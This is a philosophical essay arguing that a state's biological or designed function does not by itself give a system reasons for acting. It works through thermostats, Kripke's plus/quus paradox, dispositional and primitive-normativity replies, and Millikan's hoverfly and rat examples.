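# Why explaining that a state should cause a behaviour does not show that a system has reasons for acting

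## What it means to say that a state should cause a behaviour

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends, and at a set temperature it closes an electrical circuit that lights the furnace. The strip should close the circuit when the room is cold, and if it failed to, the owner would call the thermostat faulty. The engineer had a reason for choosing the strip, since its curvature varies with the room's temperature, but nobody supposes that the strip itself has a reason for closing the circuit.

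People and animals also have inner states that should cause certain behaviours. Hunger should make an animal look for food, and the belief that the house is on fire should make a person leave. Evolution, learning or design may account for the effects of such states, much as the engineer's choice accounts for the wiring of the strip. But a person who leaves a burning house normally has a reason for leaving and acts on it, and philosophers of mind and action disagree about what this involves beyond a state causing the behaviour it should cause. Some think that acting for a reason is a different kind of thing altogether, while others think that it is the same kind of thing in a far more complicated system. Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, uses the thermostat to illustrate the bare structure of thought leading to action: it "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing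 the switch will bring this about, and closes the switch. He puts both verbs in quotation marks, and the dispute is about what a system would need for them to apply literally.

### Three questions about one behaviour

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Someone who asks why the heater came on may want to know what caused it to come on just then, and the answer is the drop in temperature. Or she may want to know why the thermostat's bending strip turns on a heater rather than the washing machine, and the answer is that someone wired it that way years ago. If a householder, Anna, turns on the heating by hand, a visitor can also ask what her reason was. "The baby's room was getting cold" is a good answer about Anna, but it is not the same sort of answer about the thermostat,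 even when the room was getting cold.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished a behaviour's triggering cause, the event that sets it off, from its structuring cause, which is whatever arranged the system so that such an event has that effect. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates the difference with a house whose garage door opens as the day gets warmer. A guest could trace the whole mechanism, from the thermostat's strip to the circuit to the motor, without knowing why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Someone might have done it to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke.

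Dretske hoped to find the agent's reasons among the structuring causes. Suppose an animal gets food for a certain movement only while a light is on. In time, an inner state that correlates with the light comes to cause the movement because of that correlation. Dretske held that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light and so represents it, and that this is how a belief can explain what an animal does.

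Ludwig argues that if we became convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still readily explain that person's behaviour by citing reasons, although there would be no history of learning to cite. He does not want to rest his case on this intuition, and someone who thinks that having reasons requires such a history can reply that this person would only seem to have them. His second objection is harder to answer. On Dretske's account, the state gets its function by coming to cause the movement, so its having that function cannot explain why it came to cause the movement. The explanation is the earlier fact that the state was correlated with the light.

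Millikan (1993), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, grants a similar point, although she builds her whole account of the mind on functions. She writes that a thing's having a function is "a causally impotent fact about it". The thermostat's strip closes the circuit because it bends, and the fact that it should close the circuit is not an additional cause.

### Tendencies, functions and rules

A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not the response is correct. A watch that loses five minutes a day has a disposition to do so, but no one would say that it should lose time.

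A *designed function* is an effect that somebody made or installed a thing to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a laptop's trackpad, whose function is to move the cursor because its designers meant it to do that. The "should" in such cases comes from people. Lockery and Stich remark that the thermostat is therefore not very interesting to anyone who wants to understand minds, since the engineer's own beliefs and goals remain unexplained.

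Living things have parts with functions too, and most philosophers in this debate want to account for these functions without a designer. A *selected function* is an effect that earlier items of a kind had and that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce, but the noise did not, so pumping is the heart's function.

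Something can have a function without having the disposition to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a hypothetical man, Joe, whose malfunctioning pineal gland cannot secrete melatonin. The gland counts as malfunctioning because secreting melatonin is still its function, even though it has lost the disposition to do so. Proper functioning also differs from what usually happens. Millikan observes that most little fish end up inside bigger fish, which is the average outcome for a little fish but not the biologically normal one.

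*Normal conditions* are the conditions one must cite to explain how something successfully performed its function in the past. For a heart, they include a supply of blood and a connection to the right vessels. They need not be common. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of sperm, whose normal conditions include the presence of an ovum, although very few sperm ever meet one. A system can fail because it is faulty or because its normal conditions are absent. A thermostat is faulty if its strip has rusted stiff, but if the strip bends as it should during a power cut, the house stays cold because of a fault outside the thermostat.

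Rules need a similar distinction. To *conform to* a rule is to behave as the rule says, whatever the cause. To *follow* a rule is to behave as it says because of the rule, so that the behaviour can be correct or mistaken by that rule. A parked car that slips its brake and rolls down the left-hand side of a British street conforms to the rule of keeping left. A driver who keeps left because that is the rule follows it, and if she absent-mindedly drifts to the right, she has made a mistake by that rule. Philosophers disagree about what this "because" means. The thermostat in Ludwig's house conforms to the rule "turn on the heater below 68 degrees", but we would need an argument to show that this is the thermostat's rule and not just a convenient description of what it does.

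### Three senses of "reason"

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone notices it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) mentions a funny joke that would embarrass someone. The fact that the joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it would embarrass someone is a reason not to, even if the teller has noticed neither fact.

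An *agent's reason* is the consideration in light of which an agent acts. Much of the literature calls it a motivating reason. In an example from *How many kinds of reasons?* (Alvarez, 2009), Mike sells his car because he needs cash. His need for cash is his reason because he took it to count in favour of selling.

An *explanatory reason* is any fact that explains why something happened, even if the agent never considered it. In Alvarez's example, Fred gives a lot of money to charity because he is generous. His generosity explains the gifts, but it is not what he sees as a reason to give. Events without an agent also have explanatory reasons. A rise in pressure may be the reason why an explosion happened, but as Alvarez points out, it is not the explosion's reason for occurring.

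Alvarez insists that favouring an action, motivating it and explaining it are different roles, though a single fact can play all three. For example, the fact that the baby's room is cold favours turning on the heating, motivates Anna to turn it on, and explains why it came on. When someone acts on a mistaken belief, a single fact may not play all three roles. In the encyclopedia's example, Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. There is no normative reason for the killing, since she is faithful (and it is doubtful that infidelity could ever be such a reason).

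When a thermostat lights a furnace, the cold explains why the furnace lit. It is probably also a reason to light the furnace, for the sake of whoever lives in the house. But neither fact makes the cold the thermostat's reason for lighting it.

### The disputed inference

With these terms it is possible to set out the line of thought that leads from functions to reasons:

1. States of this kind exist because they produced behaviour B.
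2. B achieved purpose P under conditions C.
3. So the state should cause B.
4. So the system has a reason to do B and does B for that reason.

Applied to the thermostat, the argument goes like this. Engineers keep installing such strips because they close circuits in the cold. Closing the circuit keeps the house warm if there is current and fuel. Therefore, this strip should close the circuit. Therefore, the thermostat has a reason to light the furnace, and lights it for that reason. Hardly anyone accepts this last step. It seems much more natural when the state is a belief and the system is a person, but the argument has the same form in both cases, so its form cannot be what justifies the step.

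Step 3 is fairly safe as long as "should" describes proper working, meaning that a state of this kind causes B when it is in good order and the conditions are right. A doctor who says that Joe's gland should secrete melatonin is distinguishing healthy glands from faulty ones, not giving advice. According to the encyclopedia's entry on mental content, philosophers who base content on functions usually understand the norms involved as descriptive. Also according to the entry, they may all agree that no claim about what anyone ought to do follows from a function without further premises.

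Step 4 needs more than proper working, in two respects. First, it says that the system has a reason to do B, which means that something counts in favour of B. Proper working does not guarantee this. A thumbscrew that works properly crushes thumbs, but that does not count in favour of crushing them. Selected functions did the organism's ancestors some good, but we need another premise to conclude that what helped a trait spread among those ancestors counts in favour of an act by their descendant today.

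According to step 4, the system also does B *for* that reason. This may be false even if the system has a reason to do B and does B. In the encyclopedia's example, a tax on sugary drinks would reduce obesity in children, but a corrupt Chancellor introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. There is a good reason to introduce the tax, but she does not act for that reason. Ludwig makes a related distinction between two things an action explanation does. It explains why this behaviour occurred and not some other, and it shows what was to be said for the behaviour from the agent's point of view. Steps 1 to 3 may help with the causal explanation, but they do not mention a point of view.

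The literature offers several candidates for the missing premise:

- a standard of correctness that holds for the system itself, and not only for its maker or an observer;
- a purpose that guides what the system does;
- a consideration that favours the act;
- the right link between that consideration and the act;
- recognition of the consideration as a reason.

A philosopher may require more than one of these, and recognition is the most demanding. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, requires it for what he calls actions done for reasons, in which the agent is aware of his reasons as reasons and acts partly because of that awareness. He does not require it for all purposive action, since some actions occur because they are in fact reasonable, while the agent cares only about the outcome. One objection to requiring recognition in general, recorded in the encyclopedia's entry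 on reasons, is that animals and young children may act for reasons without being able to think of their actions as good.

Some philosophers hold that a system with a rich enough function needs nothing more to have reasons for acting. Butterfill calls philosophers Teleologists if they think an action's function determines which reasons explain it, and Mentalists if they think the contents of the agent's mind do. He counts Millikan as a Teleologist. She thinks beliefs serve an organism by modelling its surroundings, and desires by modelling its goals. In practical thinking, the organism adjusts these models until it finds a way from its present situation to the desired one. Explaining an act by the agent's reasons then means presenting it as the proper operation of this system, or as a departure from it. For Millikan, this is the same general form of explanation as saying that a washing machine's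 door is locked because the machine has not finished spinning.

Millikan argues that functions derived from the past can cover new behaviour, which matters because people act on thoughts that nobody has had before. Her example is a photocopier, whose function is to reproduce whatever pattern is put into it. Given a new original, it has the function of producing a pattern that perhaps no copier has ever produced. In the same way, general capacities for forming beliefs and desires could give a function to a belief that nobody has had before. If she is right, the way to repair the inference is to say much more in steps 1 and 2 about what the states did and how they did it. Her opponents then have to identify something that acting for a reason requires and that no function, however elaborate, could provide.

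## Adding 68 and 57: why a disposition does not settle which rule is followed

Suppose Clara learned to add as a child but has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. She seems to be following a rule, not merely conforming to one. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that someone like Clara is following the rule for addition. He found the problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, but suspected that Wittgenstein would not have approved of all of Kripke's formulations (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kripke's Wittgenstein*).

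Clara's disposition to give sums is not enough to make her a rule-follower. If it were, a thermostat that tends to light the furnace in the cold would also be following a rule, and we could easily infer what a state should cause from what it tends to cause.

### One record, two rules

Kripke imagines a sceptic who tells Clara that she should have answered 5. The sceptic suggests that she has always used "plus" for a different function, quus:

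- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

So 7 quus 5 is 12, and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as with addition. Clara could have worked through all 3,249 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 56, and all her answers would fit both functions.

The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but disputes that "plus", as Clara used it, stood for the function that gives sums. He grants her a perfect memory and lets her cite any fact she likes, including facts about what went on in her mind. He thinks there was no fact about what she meant for her to know, which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, is different from asking how she could know it. He calls the quus hypothesis wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about Clara must make it so, and he challenges her to produce it. That fact must also explain why she is right to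 be confident that she should say 125.

Clara might reply that she never relied on examples alone, because she learned a method. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles, counts out y more, pushes the heaps together and counts all the marbles. But the sceptic can treat "count" as he treated "plus". Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", where quounting a heap is the same as counting it unless the heap came from joining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5.

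A mental picture would not help her either. Fowke (2009), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Thinking about Thought*, describes someone who learned the word "green" by picturing a patch of green and telling herself to use the word only for things of the same colour. The sceptic can then ask what she meant by "colour". Every instruction seems to need another instruction for how to interpret it, and Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom also use this regress.

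### What Clara would have said

Dispositions are an attractive way to stop the regress because, unlike instructions, they do not need to be interpreted. Before anyone asked Clara for 68 + 57, it was already true that she would say 125 if asked. This seems to be just the kind of fact about her that distinguishes plus from quus. Kripke raised three objections to relying on dispositions.

One is that Clara has dispositions only for numbers up to a certain size. Suppose she were asked to add two numbers of ten billion digits each. Reading out the first at a digit a second would take more than three centuries, so she would not give any answer. Her dispositions therefore fit addition and "skaddition" equally well, where skaddition gives the sum of any numbers small enough for her to have a disposition to add them, and otherwise 5. Unlike quus, which differs from addition on sums she had not yet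 done, skaddition differs from it only on sums she would never do.

Another objection is that a theory based on dispositions cannot account for mistakes. Suppose that someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If she means whatever function her answers fit, we cannot say, as we would like to, that she means plus and keeps getting it wrong, because her answers are all correct for the function she means. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, shows that the same problem arises outside arithmetic. On a dark night, a person who means horse by "horse" may apply the word to a cow that looks enough like one. A theory that reads meaning off all her tendencies must say that her word means "horse or cow", and that she was right about the cow.

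Kripke considered his remaining objection the most important. Even if Clara's dispositions covered every number and never produced a wrong answer, they would establish only that she *will* answer 125, whereas if she means plus, she *should* answer 125 to keep to what she meant. In Kripke's words, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." Suppose that she is tired, forgets to carry the ten, and says 115. An observer who predicted 125 was wrong, but Clara has also made a mistake, and the failed prediction does not explain why her answer is a mistake.

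### The adding machine

Kripke considers calculators as a possible answer to the sceptic. Nobody doubts that a calculator adds, and it has no private meanings to worry about, so perhaps the rule for addition is built into the machine.

Kripke replied that an actual machine is as finite as a person and can also break down, as when wires melt or gears slip. Suppose a slipping gear stops a machine from carrying tens, so that it shows 115 for 68 + 57. The descriptions "adds, but has a fault" and "computes a function on which 68 and 57 yield 115" fit its behaviour equally well. We say it has a fault because its designer meant it to add. If another designer had built an identical machine and wanted the gear to slip, perhaps to show schoolchildren what happens when they forget to carry, her machine would be working correctly.

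So two machines can have exactly the same dispositions even though only one of them is faulty. Which function a machine should compute depends on something beyond its behaviour. Here, as with the thermostat, it depends on the designer's intentions. This does not help Clara answer the sceptic, because he can then ask what made it true that the designer meant plus.

### Ideal conditions

Many philosophers think Kripke's version of the dispositional view is too crude. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even when it is in a saturated solution and does not dissolve. *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (Ginsborg 2011) explains how this point is meant to defend the dispositional view. Clara might likewise be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, although she would die before she could add very large ones and is sometimes careless with small ones. What she means would then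 depend on what she would say under ideal conditions.

Kripke thought that there was a problem with any way of specifying these conditions. If we describe them in physical terms, giving Clara a much bigger brain and a much longer life, we have no idea what she would do. She might go mad, or start answering as if by a quus-like rule. We might instead say that she would give the sum if she had the means to carry out her intentions regarding these numbers. This is true if she intends to add, but whether she does is the sceptic's question.

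Boghossian finds the first half of this dilemma unconvincing, and borrows a reply from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. No one knows everything that would be true if gases were ideal, but we know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure. Likewise, we may know that Clara would give sums without knowing what else would be true of her. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that the objection denies that such extended dispositions exist at all, rather than claiming that we are ignorant of them. Boghossian accepts that one cannot idealise at will, since a tortoise is not able to overtake a hare just because it would if it were much bigger and faster. He thinks Kripke has to show that idealising Clara is like idealising the tortoise and not like idealising the gas. Nobody has a systematic account of which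 idealisations are allowed, so this part of the dispute seems to me a draw at best for the dispositionalist.

Mistakes are harder to idealise away. The theorist would have to describe conditions that exclude every error without mentioning what anyone means or believes, because meaning and belief are what the theory is supposed to explain. Boghossian argues that this is impossible. In his example, a man sees a currawong, an Australian bird that resembles a magpie, and thinks it is a magpie. He may think so because he believes that magpies look like that, that all the birds nearby are magpies, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. Endlessly many background beliefs could lead him to the error, and ideal conditions would have to exclude them all. To exclude them without mentioning beliefs, the theorist would need to say in purely physical or biological terms what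 makes a state a belief with a certain content. A theorist who could say that would already have explained content and would not need the dispositions.

Boghossian directs this argument at any theory on which a person's word means whatever she would apply it to in conditions where she could not make a mistake, including theories that appeal to the conditions in which evolved mechanisms work properly. He declines to say whether Millikan's theory is one of them. He also allows that if someone could identify a mechanism's proper functioning without circularity, this might conceivably capture how a person *should* respond as well as how she does.

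Some philosophers look to other people, rather than to ideal conditions, for a standard of correctness. On the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, no fact about Clara makes it true that she means plus, but the rest of us can say that she does as long as her answers agree with ours often enough. Some have gone further and proposed that a correct answer is just one that agrees with the community's dispositions. Boghossian objects that communities make mistakes too. If one person takes a horsey-looking cow for a horse on a dark night, 17,000 people like her will probably do the same, and on this proposal they would all be right.

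### Going on from 40 to 42

Even a perfect account of ideal conditions might not answer Kripke's main objection. As Ginsborg remarks, we do not say that salt is doing as it ought when it dissolves, or that it has made a mistake when it does not. We say only that it has or has not manifested its disposition. One could respond, as Boghossian's anti-reductionist opponents of Kripke do, that meaning plus is a basic state that no one can explain in other terms. Kripke thought this reply perhaps irrefutable but "desperate", because it leaves it a mystery how a state of a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many questions. Ginsborg looks for a position between reducing meaning to dispositions and treating it as basic.

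Ginsborg thinks that Kripke and his critics both assume that Clara can be entitled to say "I should answer 125" only if she can first establish which rule she was following. A child might learn to count by twos by listening to other people and joining in. After 40, she says 42. If someone suggests that she should have said 43, she is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next. Yet she may not be able to say what 40 plus 2 is, or what the step from 40 to 42 has in common with the step from 38 to 40. She takes 42 to fit what she has said so far, but not because she recognises a rule that it conforms to. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*.

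A parrot can learn to say "green" when it sees something green. Its training explains why it says "green" and not "grün", and its innate tendencies explain why it also says it of a green apple, even if everything green in its training was inedible. Ginsborg explains the child's behaviour in the same way. Training and human nature lead her to say 42, not her sense that 42 is appropriate. The difference is that the child has this sense, which Ginsborg assumes the parrot lacks.

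Ginsborg adds this attitude to the dispositional view. Clara means plus if she is disposed to give sums and, in giving them, to regard each answer as appropriate in light of how she has used "plus" before. When she forgets to carry and says 115, she fails to do what she is disposed to regard as appropriate. This is why we can say that she made a mistake, but could not say that the salt did.

Another child might find it just as natural and appropriate to say 43 after 40 as the first child finds it to say 42. Ginsborg answers that 42 is appropriate and 43 is not, and that our intuition about this outweighs any theoretical thought that the two children are on a par. No neutral principle supports the intuition, but she thinks that justifying anything by rules depends on such intuitions. This will hardly satisfy a sceptic, but the sceptic owes her an argument that appropriateness always requires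 a rule, which, as she rightly says, Kripke assumes without argument.

Her account also has drawbacks, which she acknowledges. It assumes that the child can think of a response as appropriate, so it does not explain all thought in terms of something simpler. And she assumes that others can deal with the problems of finitude and error. The second assumption matters because someone who regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5 may also feel that 10 fits. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, a critical discussion of her view, finds no motive for preferring it to the views of Barry Stroud and John McDowell, who do not try to reduce meaning to anything else.

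Ginsborg's account faces a further difficulty if following a rule means behaving as it says *because of* the rule. She holds that the sense of appropriateness that distinguishes the child from the parrot does not explain why the child says 42. She maintains that it still makes a difference, since the child does not respond blindly. But the difference is in how the child regards her answer, not in what produces it.

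### Whether meaning plus implies an "ought"

Kripke's main objection also has critics who deny that there is any "should" for the dispositionalist to explain. One is Boghossian, a former ally, who in 1989 equated the normativity of meaning with the fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and not to others. In *Is Meaning Normative?*, he withdrew the label "normative". Calling 125 "correct" may just be calling it true, and if Clara means plus but wants to mislead the person who asked her, it is not obvious that she should say 125. She should say it if she wants to tell the truth, but any fact can yield an "ought" of that sort. If it is raining and she wants to stay dry, she should take an umbrella, but no one concludes from this that rain is normative.

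Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss make a similar point about where the "ought" comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, the meaning of "green" only sorts possible uses of the word into two groups. If we ought to speak the truth, we ought to apply "green" only to green things, but this obligation comes from the added norm about truth.

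Anandi Hattiangadi argues that it is hard to state what a word's meaning is supposed to require of us. *Semantic normativity* (2008) reports her example that we cannot be required to call all red things "red", because no one can do that, and "ought" implies "can". A weaker requirement, to call *only* red things "red", can be met, but a liar violates it while still meaning red by "red".

Ginsborg agrees that meaning something by a word does not give anyone a reason to use it correctly, since a person can have good reason to use a word incorrectly. She thinks Kripke needs much less. If Clara means plus, then 115 is a mistake, but without some such assumption it is only a number that differs from the sum. Even if "mistake" here just means "false answer", as the critics can reply, the dispositionalist still has to explain what makes 115 false as an answer to Clara's question, when it would be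 true if she meant something else. Boghossian has had second thoughts about the word "normativity", but he still holds that capturing this in dispositional terms is a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* found little consensus in its 2018 edition on whether meaning is normative, but the objection from mistakes does not depend on there being one.

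Boghossian thinks that Clara may say what she likes about 68 + 57, but that she ought to *believe* only what is true about it, whatever she wants, because belief by its nature aims at truth. He attributes this "ought" to belief rather than to content as such, because someone can merely entertain the thought that 68 + 57 is 115 without violating any norm.

Glüer and Wikforss have another argument, which also applies to belief. They assume that if content involved norms, those norms would have to guide our thinking. But to be guided by a norm, in the sense of intentionally following it, one must already have thoughts with content, so a regress threatens. *Norms of Intentionality* replies that some norms do not guide anyone in this way. Because of its purpose, a map of Eugene, Oregon, ought to match the city's streets, and it is incorrect if it does not, even though a map cannot follow a norm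 or do anything else intentionally.

In an example from the same paper, a man draws a map of Eugene from memory while a city planner draws a proposal for changing the city. By coincidence, the two sheets are identical down to the last molecule. Any difference from the actual streets is an error in the map but not in the plan. Like Kripke's two adding machines, the sheets have all the same dispositions, but different standards apply to them because their makers had different purposes.

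A disposition alone does not establish what Clara should answer, even in the thin sense in which 115 is a mistake. A purpose might establish this, but nobody designed Clara for a purpose, as people design maps. *Naturalistic Reduction* (Yablo 2011) describes Millikan's proposal as reaching back to evolutionary history. Whether a selected function can favour plus over quus is still an open question.

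## The hoverfly: how evolutionary history settles what a state should cause

Male hoverflies spend much of the day hovering in one spot, which keeps their flight muscles warm, and dart off as soon as a female passes. They also dart after pebbles, midges and distant birds. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) uses these flies to answer Kripke's sceptic. She agrees with the sceptic that neither Clara's past answers nor her dispositions make it true that she means plus. But she argues that meaning to follow a rule is having the purpose of following it, and that going wrong is failing in that purpose. So she has to explain what it is to have a purpose.

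Having a purpose cannot always involve telling oneself what to do. Instructions need interpreting, so the regress that began with Clara's marbles would start again. Millikan concludes that the most basic purposes are ones their owner does not represent. She identifies them with biological purposes, such as the heart's purpose of pumping blood, which are selected functions.

Millikan thus has three ways of conforming to a rule. A creature may merely coincide with the rule, as Clara's early sums coincide with the rule for quus. It may purposefully follow a rule that it has expressed, like a cook working through a recipe. Or it may purposefully conform to a rule that it has never expressed. The cook does this too, since she must already have some way of letting a recipe guide her. Millikan starts with the hoverfly because he seems so unlikely to have anything like a recipe.

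### How the male turns

A male who flew straight at a passing female would arrive where she had just been. Instead, he turns away from her and accelerates in a straight line, so that their paths meet. The right line depends on where she is, how far away she is, how fast she is flying and in what direction. Three regularities simplify his task. Females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about the same distance, roughly 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second. And he himself always accelerates at about the same rate, 30 to 35 metres per second squared. With these quantities fixed, the right course depends only on where her image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving. According to the field study on which Millikan relies, males turn by this rule, with angles in degrees and velocity in degrees per second:

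- turn = angle of the image − one tenth of its angular velocity ± 180°

In Millikan's example, the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second. Suppose that the female appears 60 degrees to the male's right and that her image is drifting further to the right. Subtracting a tenth of 100 from 60 leaves 50, and subtracting 180 from 50 gives −130, so he should turn 130 degrees to the left. (Adding 180 gives 230 degrees to the right, which leaves him facing the same way.)

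Trigonometry shows why this works. If the image of an approaching female does not move, she is coming straight at him, and he should point directly away from her and let her catch up, which in the example would be a turn of 120 degrees. But her image is moving, so she will pass to one side of him. At 0.7 metres, 100 degrees per second is about 1.2 metres per second of sideways motion. If she flies at 8 metres per second, her path is about 9 degrees off the line between them. The extra 10 degrees in his turn give him nearly the same heading as hers, angled slightly towards her path.

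Millikan calls this the *proximal hoverfly rule* because it specifies how the fly should respond to a spot moving across his retina, without reference to females. The fly need not use an internal statement of the rule to calculate his response. *Understanding the mechanism of facilitation in hoverfly TSDNs* examines neurons that may help steer such chases and identifies a simple circuit that could support fast, accurate pursuit with very few computational steps.

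More recent experiments cast some doubt on the rule itself. Thyselius, Ogawa and colleagues (2023), in *Hoverfly (Eristalis tenax) pursuit of artificial targets*, kept flies in a one-metre Plexiglas cube, pulled black beads past them on a fishing line, and reconstructed the males' chases from film. The males set off after beads 6 to 91 centimetres away. How fast they first turned did not depend on how fast the bead's image was moving, although it had in field observations. Thyselius and colleagues also point out that females often fly much more slowly than the beads and pellets that males chase outdoors. The males flew more slowly in the box than they do in the field, so these results do not refute the earlier measurements. If males had never turned by Millikan's rule, conforming to it would not be one of their purposes, and she would need to find the rule that had brought them to females.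 Her argument could survive the change of example, but identifying a fly's purposes requires empirical evidence.

### Why the rule belongs to the fly

Male hoverflies still have the mechanism that turns them partly because it made their ancestors turn in accordance with the rule, which brought males and females together. Conforming to the rule is therefore a biological purpose of the mechanism and, Millikan adds, of the fly. The mechanism has many other effects, such as making the fly conspicuous to predators and causing patterns to move across his retina as he turns, but these do not help to explain why males still have it.

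The philosopher Robert Cummins had asked how a thing could be *supposed* to do something if nobody made it for that purpose. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, contrast his view of functions with Millikan's. For Cummins, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the capacities of some larger system that interests us. A part therefore always performs its function, so the function cannot be a standard that the part fails to meet. On Millikan's view, a part can fail to perform its function, because the function depends on what the part's ancestors did. A blind or crippled male hoverfly has no disposition to conform to the proximal rule, but conforming is still one of his purposes. A male who has just reached adolescence has the same purpose before his first chase. Every hoverfly also has a disposition to squash when someone steps on it, but squashing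 is not one of its purposes.

A fly can also do what the rule says without exercising any ability. Suppose the wind happens to blow a male round to face in the right direction. His turn matches the rule, but its explanation differs from the one that accounted for most of his ancestors' successes, which would mention his retina, nerves and muscles. Millikan calls that historical kind of explanation a *normal explanation*. A fly shows a *competence* only when his conformity to the rule has a normal explanation, and otherwise his turn is a biological accident. A competent fly behaves as the rule says "because of the rule" in the sense that the mechanism that turns him exists because earlier mechanisms of its kind produced turns in accordance with the rule.

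### The quoverfly

Kripke's sceptic would point out that other rules fit the same history. Suppose no male had ever seen a female whose image moved clockwise across his retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Then every successful past chase would also fit what Millikan calls the *proximal quoverfly rule*, which is to do nothing if the image is moving clockwise at a speed in that range, and otherwise to follow the hoverfly rule.

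Millikan replies that a rule must explain why the successful males caught females, as well as fit the record. The explanation is just as good without the exception, so the exception is not part of the fly's purpose. She compares this to a red, fur-lined coat, which keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red.

Millikan then supposes that the wiring that computes the turn has an unavoidable blind spot, so that no normal male ever reacts when the image moves clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. The quoverfly rule now fits the dispositions of all healthy hoverflies, as well as their past. Millikan still denies that it is their rule, because staying put at those speeds never helped a male to reproduce. The ancestors who reproduced did so because of the times they turned as the hoverfly rule requires. A male who stays put when a female's image moves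 at one of those speeds is therefore failing to fulfil one of his purposes, even though he is doing what all males of his kind are disposed to do.

This is a better answer to Kripke than an appeal to ideal conditions would be. Millikan identifies the fly's rule with the behaviour of earlier flies that helps explain why hoverflies still exist. She therefore does not have to list the conditions under which the fly could not go wrong, as she would if she identified the rule with what he would do if his eyes, wings and surroundings were perfect.

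### If you see a female, catch it

Turning at the right angle is a means of catching a female. Millikan says that the fly also has a *distal* rule, which concerns the world beyond his retina: "If you see a female, catch it." The normal explanation of how males have conformed to this rule begins with their conforming to the proximal rule about turning.

Making the right turn depends mostly on the male's health, but catching a female also depends on the wind, on whether she is the usual size and flying at the usual speed, and perhaps on whether she is willing. He is therefore much worse at conforming to the distal rule than to the proximal one. Millikan thinks conforming to the distal rule can still be his purpose, just as fertilising an egg is a sperm's purpose even though few sperm succeed.

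The male hoverfly also conforms very reliably to another rule, which is to chase everything that flies past and takes up about half a degree of his field of view. Thyselius and colleagues mention earlier reports of males pursuing much larger things too, including leaves, butterflies, hornets and bumblebees. Millikan calls chasing everything the "overkill rule" and denies that it is a purpose of the fly. Chasing helped males leave descendants only when they chased females, not birds. When a male darts after a distant bird, he shows competence in the proximal rule, because he makes the correct turn for that image, but he fails by the distal rule. Like the thermostat during the power cut, he fails without being defective.

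The distal rule is also why Millikan denies that a competence is a disposition. She argues that a simple disposition can concern only what touches a creature or is inside it, since what happens at a distance depends on everything in between. A healthy male hoverfly therefore has, at best, a disposition to conform to the proximal rule, but it would be odd to conclude that he has no ability to catch females. Similarly, someone who knows how to sharpen a drill bit may fail because her hands are cold or because the only grindstone available is not the kind she is used to.

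Creatures with different dispositions can also share a distal rule. Male hoverflies plot a course to intercept females, while male houseflies follow them around, but both are trying to catch females. Millikan thinks the same is true of language. Two people can mean the same thing by "acid" even if they test for acid in different ways, because both purpose to say "this is acid" when and only when the thing in front of them is acid. ("To purpose" is her verb for having a purpose, whether or not one represents it.) Their tests are their proximal rules, and a person can apply a test perfectly and still say something false.

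### The rat that will not eat soap

The hoverfly inherits his rule, while people have to learn to add. Millikan uses experiments on rats to show that a creature can acquire biological purposes by learning. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating a certain food will afterwards avoid anything that tastes the same, but not food that merely looks the same, or nesting material that it dragged home shortly before falling ill. So rats seem to have a special mechanism for conforming to a rule: if you fall ill after eating something, never again eat anything that tastes like it. The more distal purpose of this mechanism is to keep rats from eating poison.

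If a rat eats soap and falls ill, it acquires the purpose of not eating what tastes like soap. Millikan points out that this purpose follows logically from the inherited rule and the fact that the rat fell ill after eating soap. It would follow even if this had never happened to another rat, and so no rat had ever had that purpose before. The hoverfly's purposes can be new in the same way. Perhaps no male hoverfly has ever seen an image at 60 degrees moving at 100 degrees per second, but the first one that does will have the purpose of turning 130 degrees.

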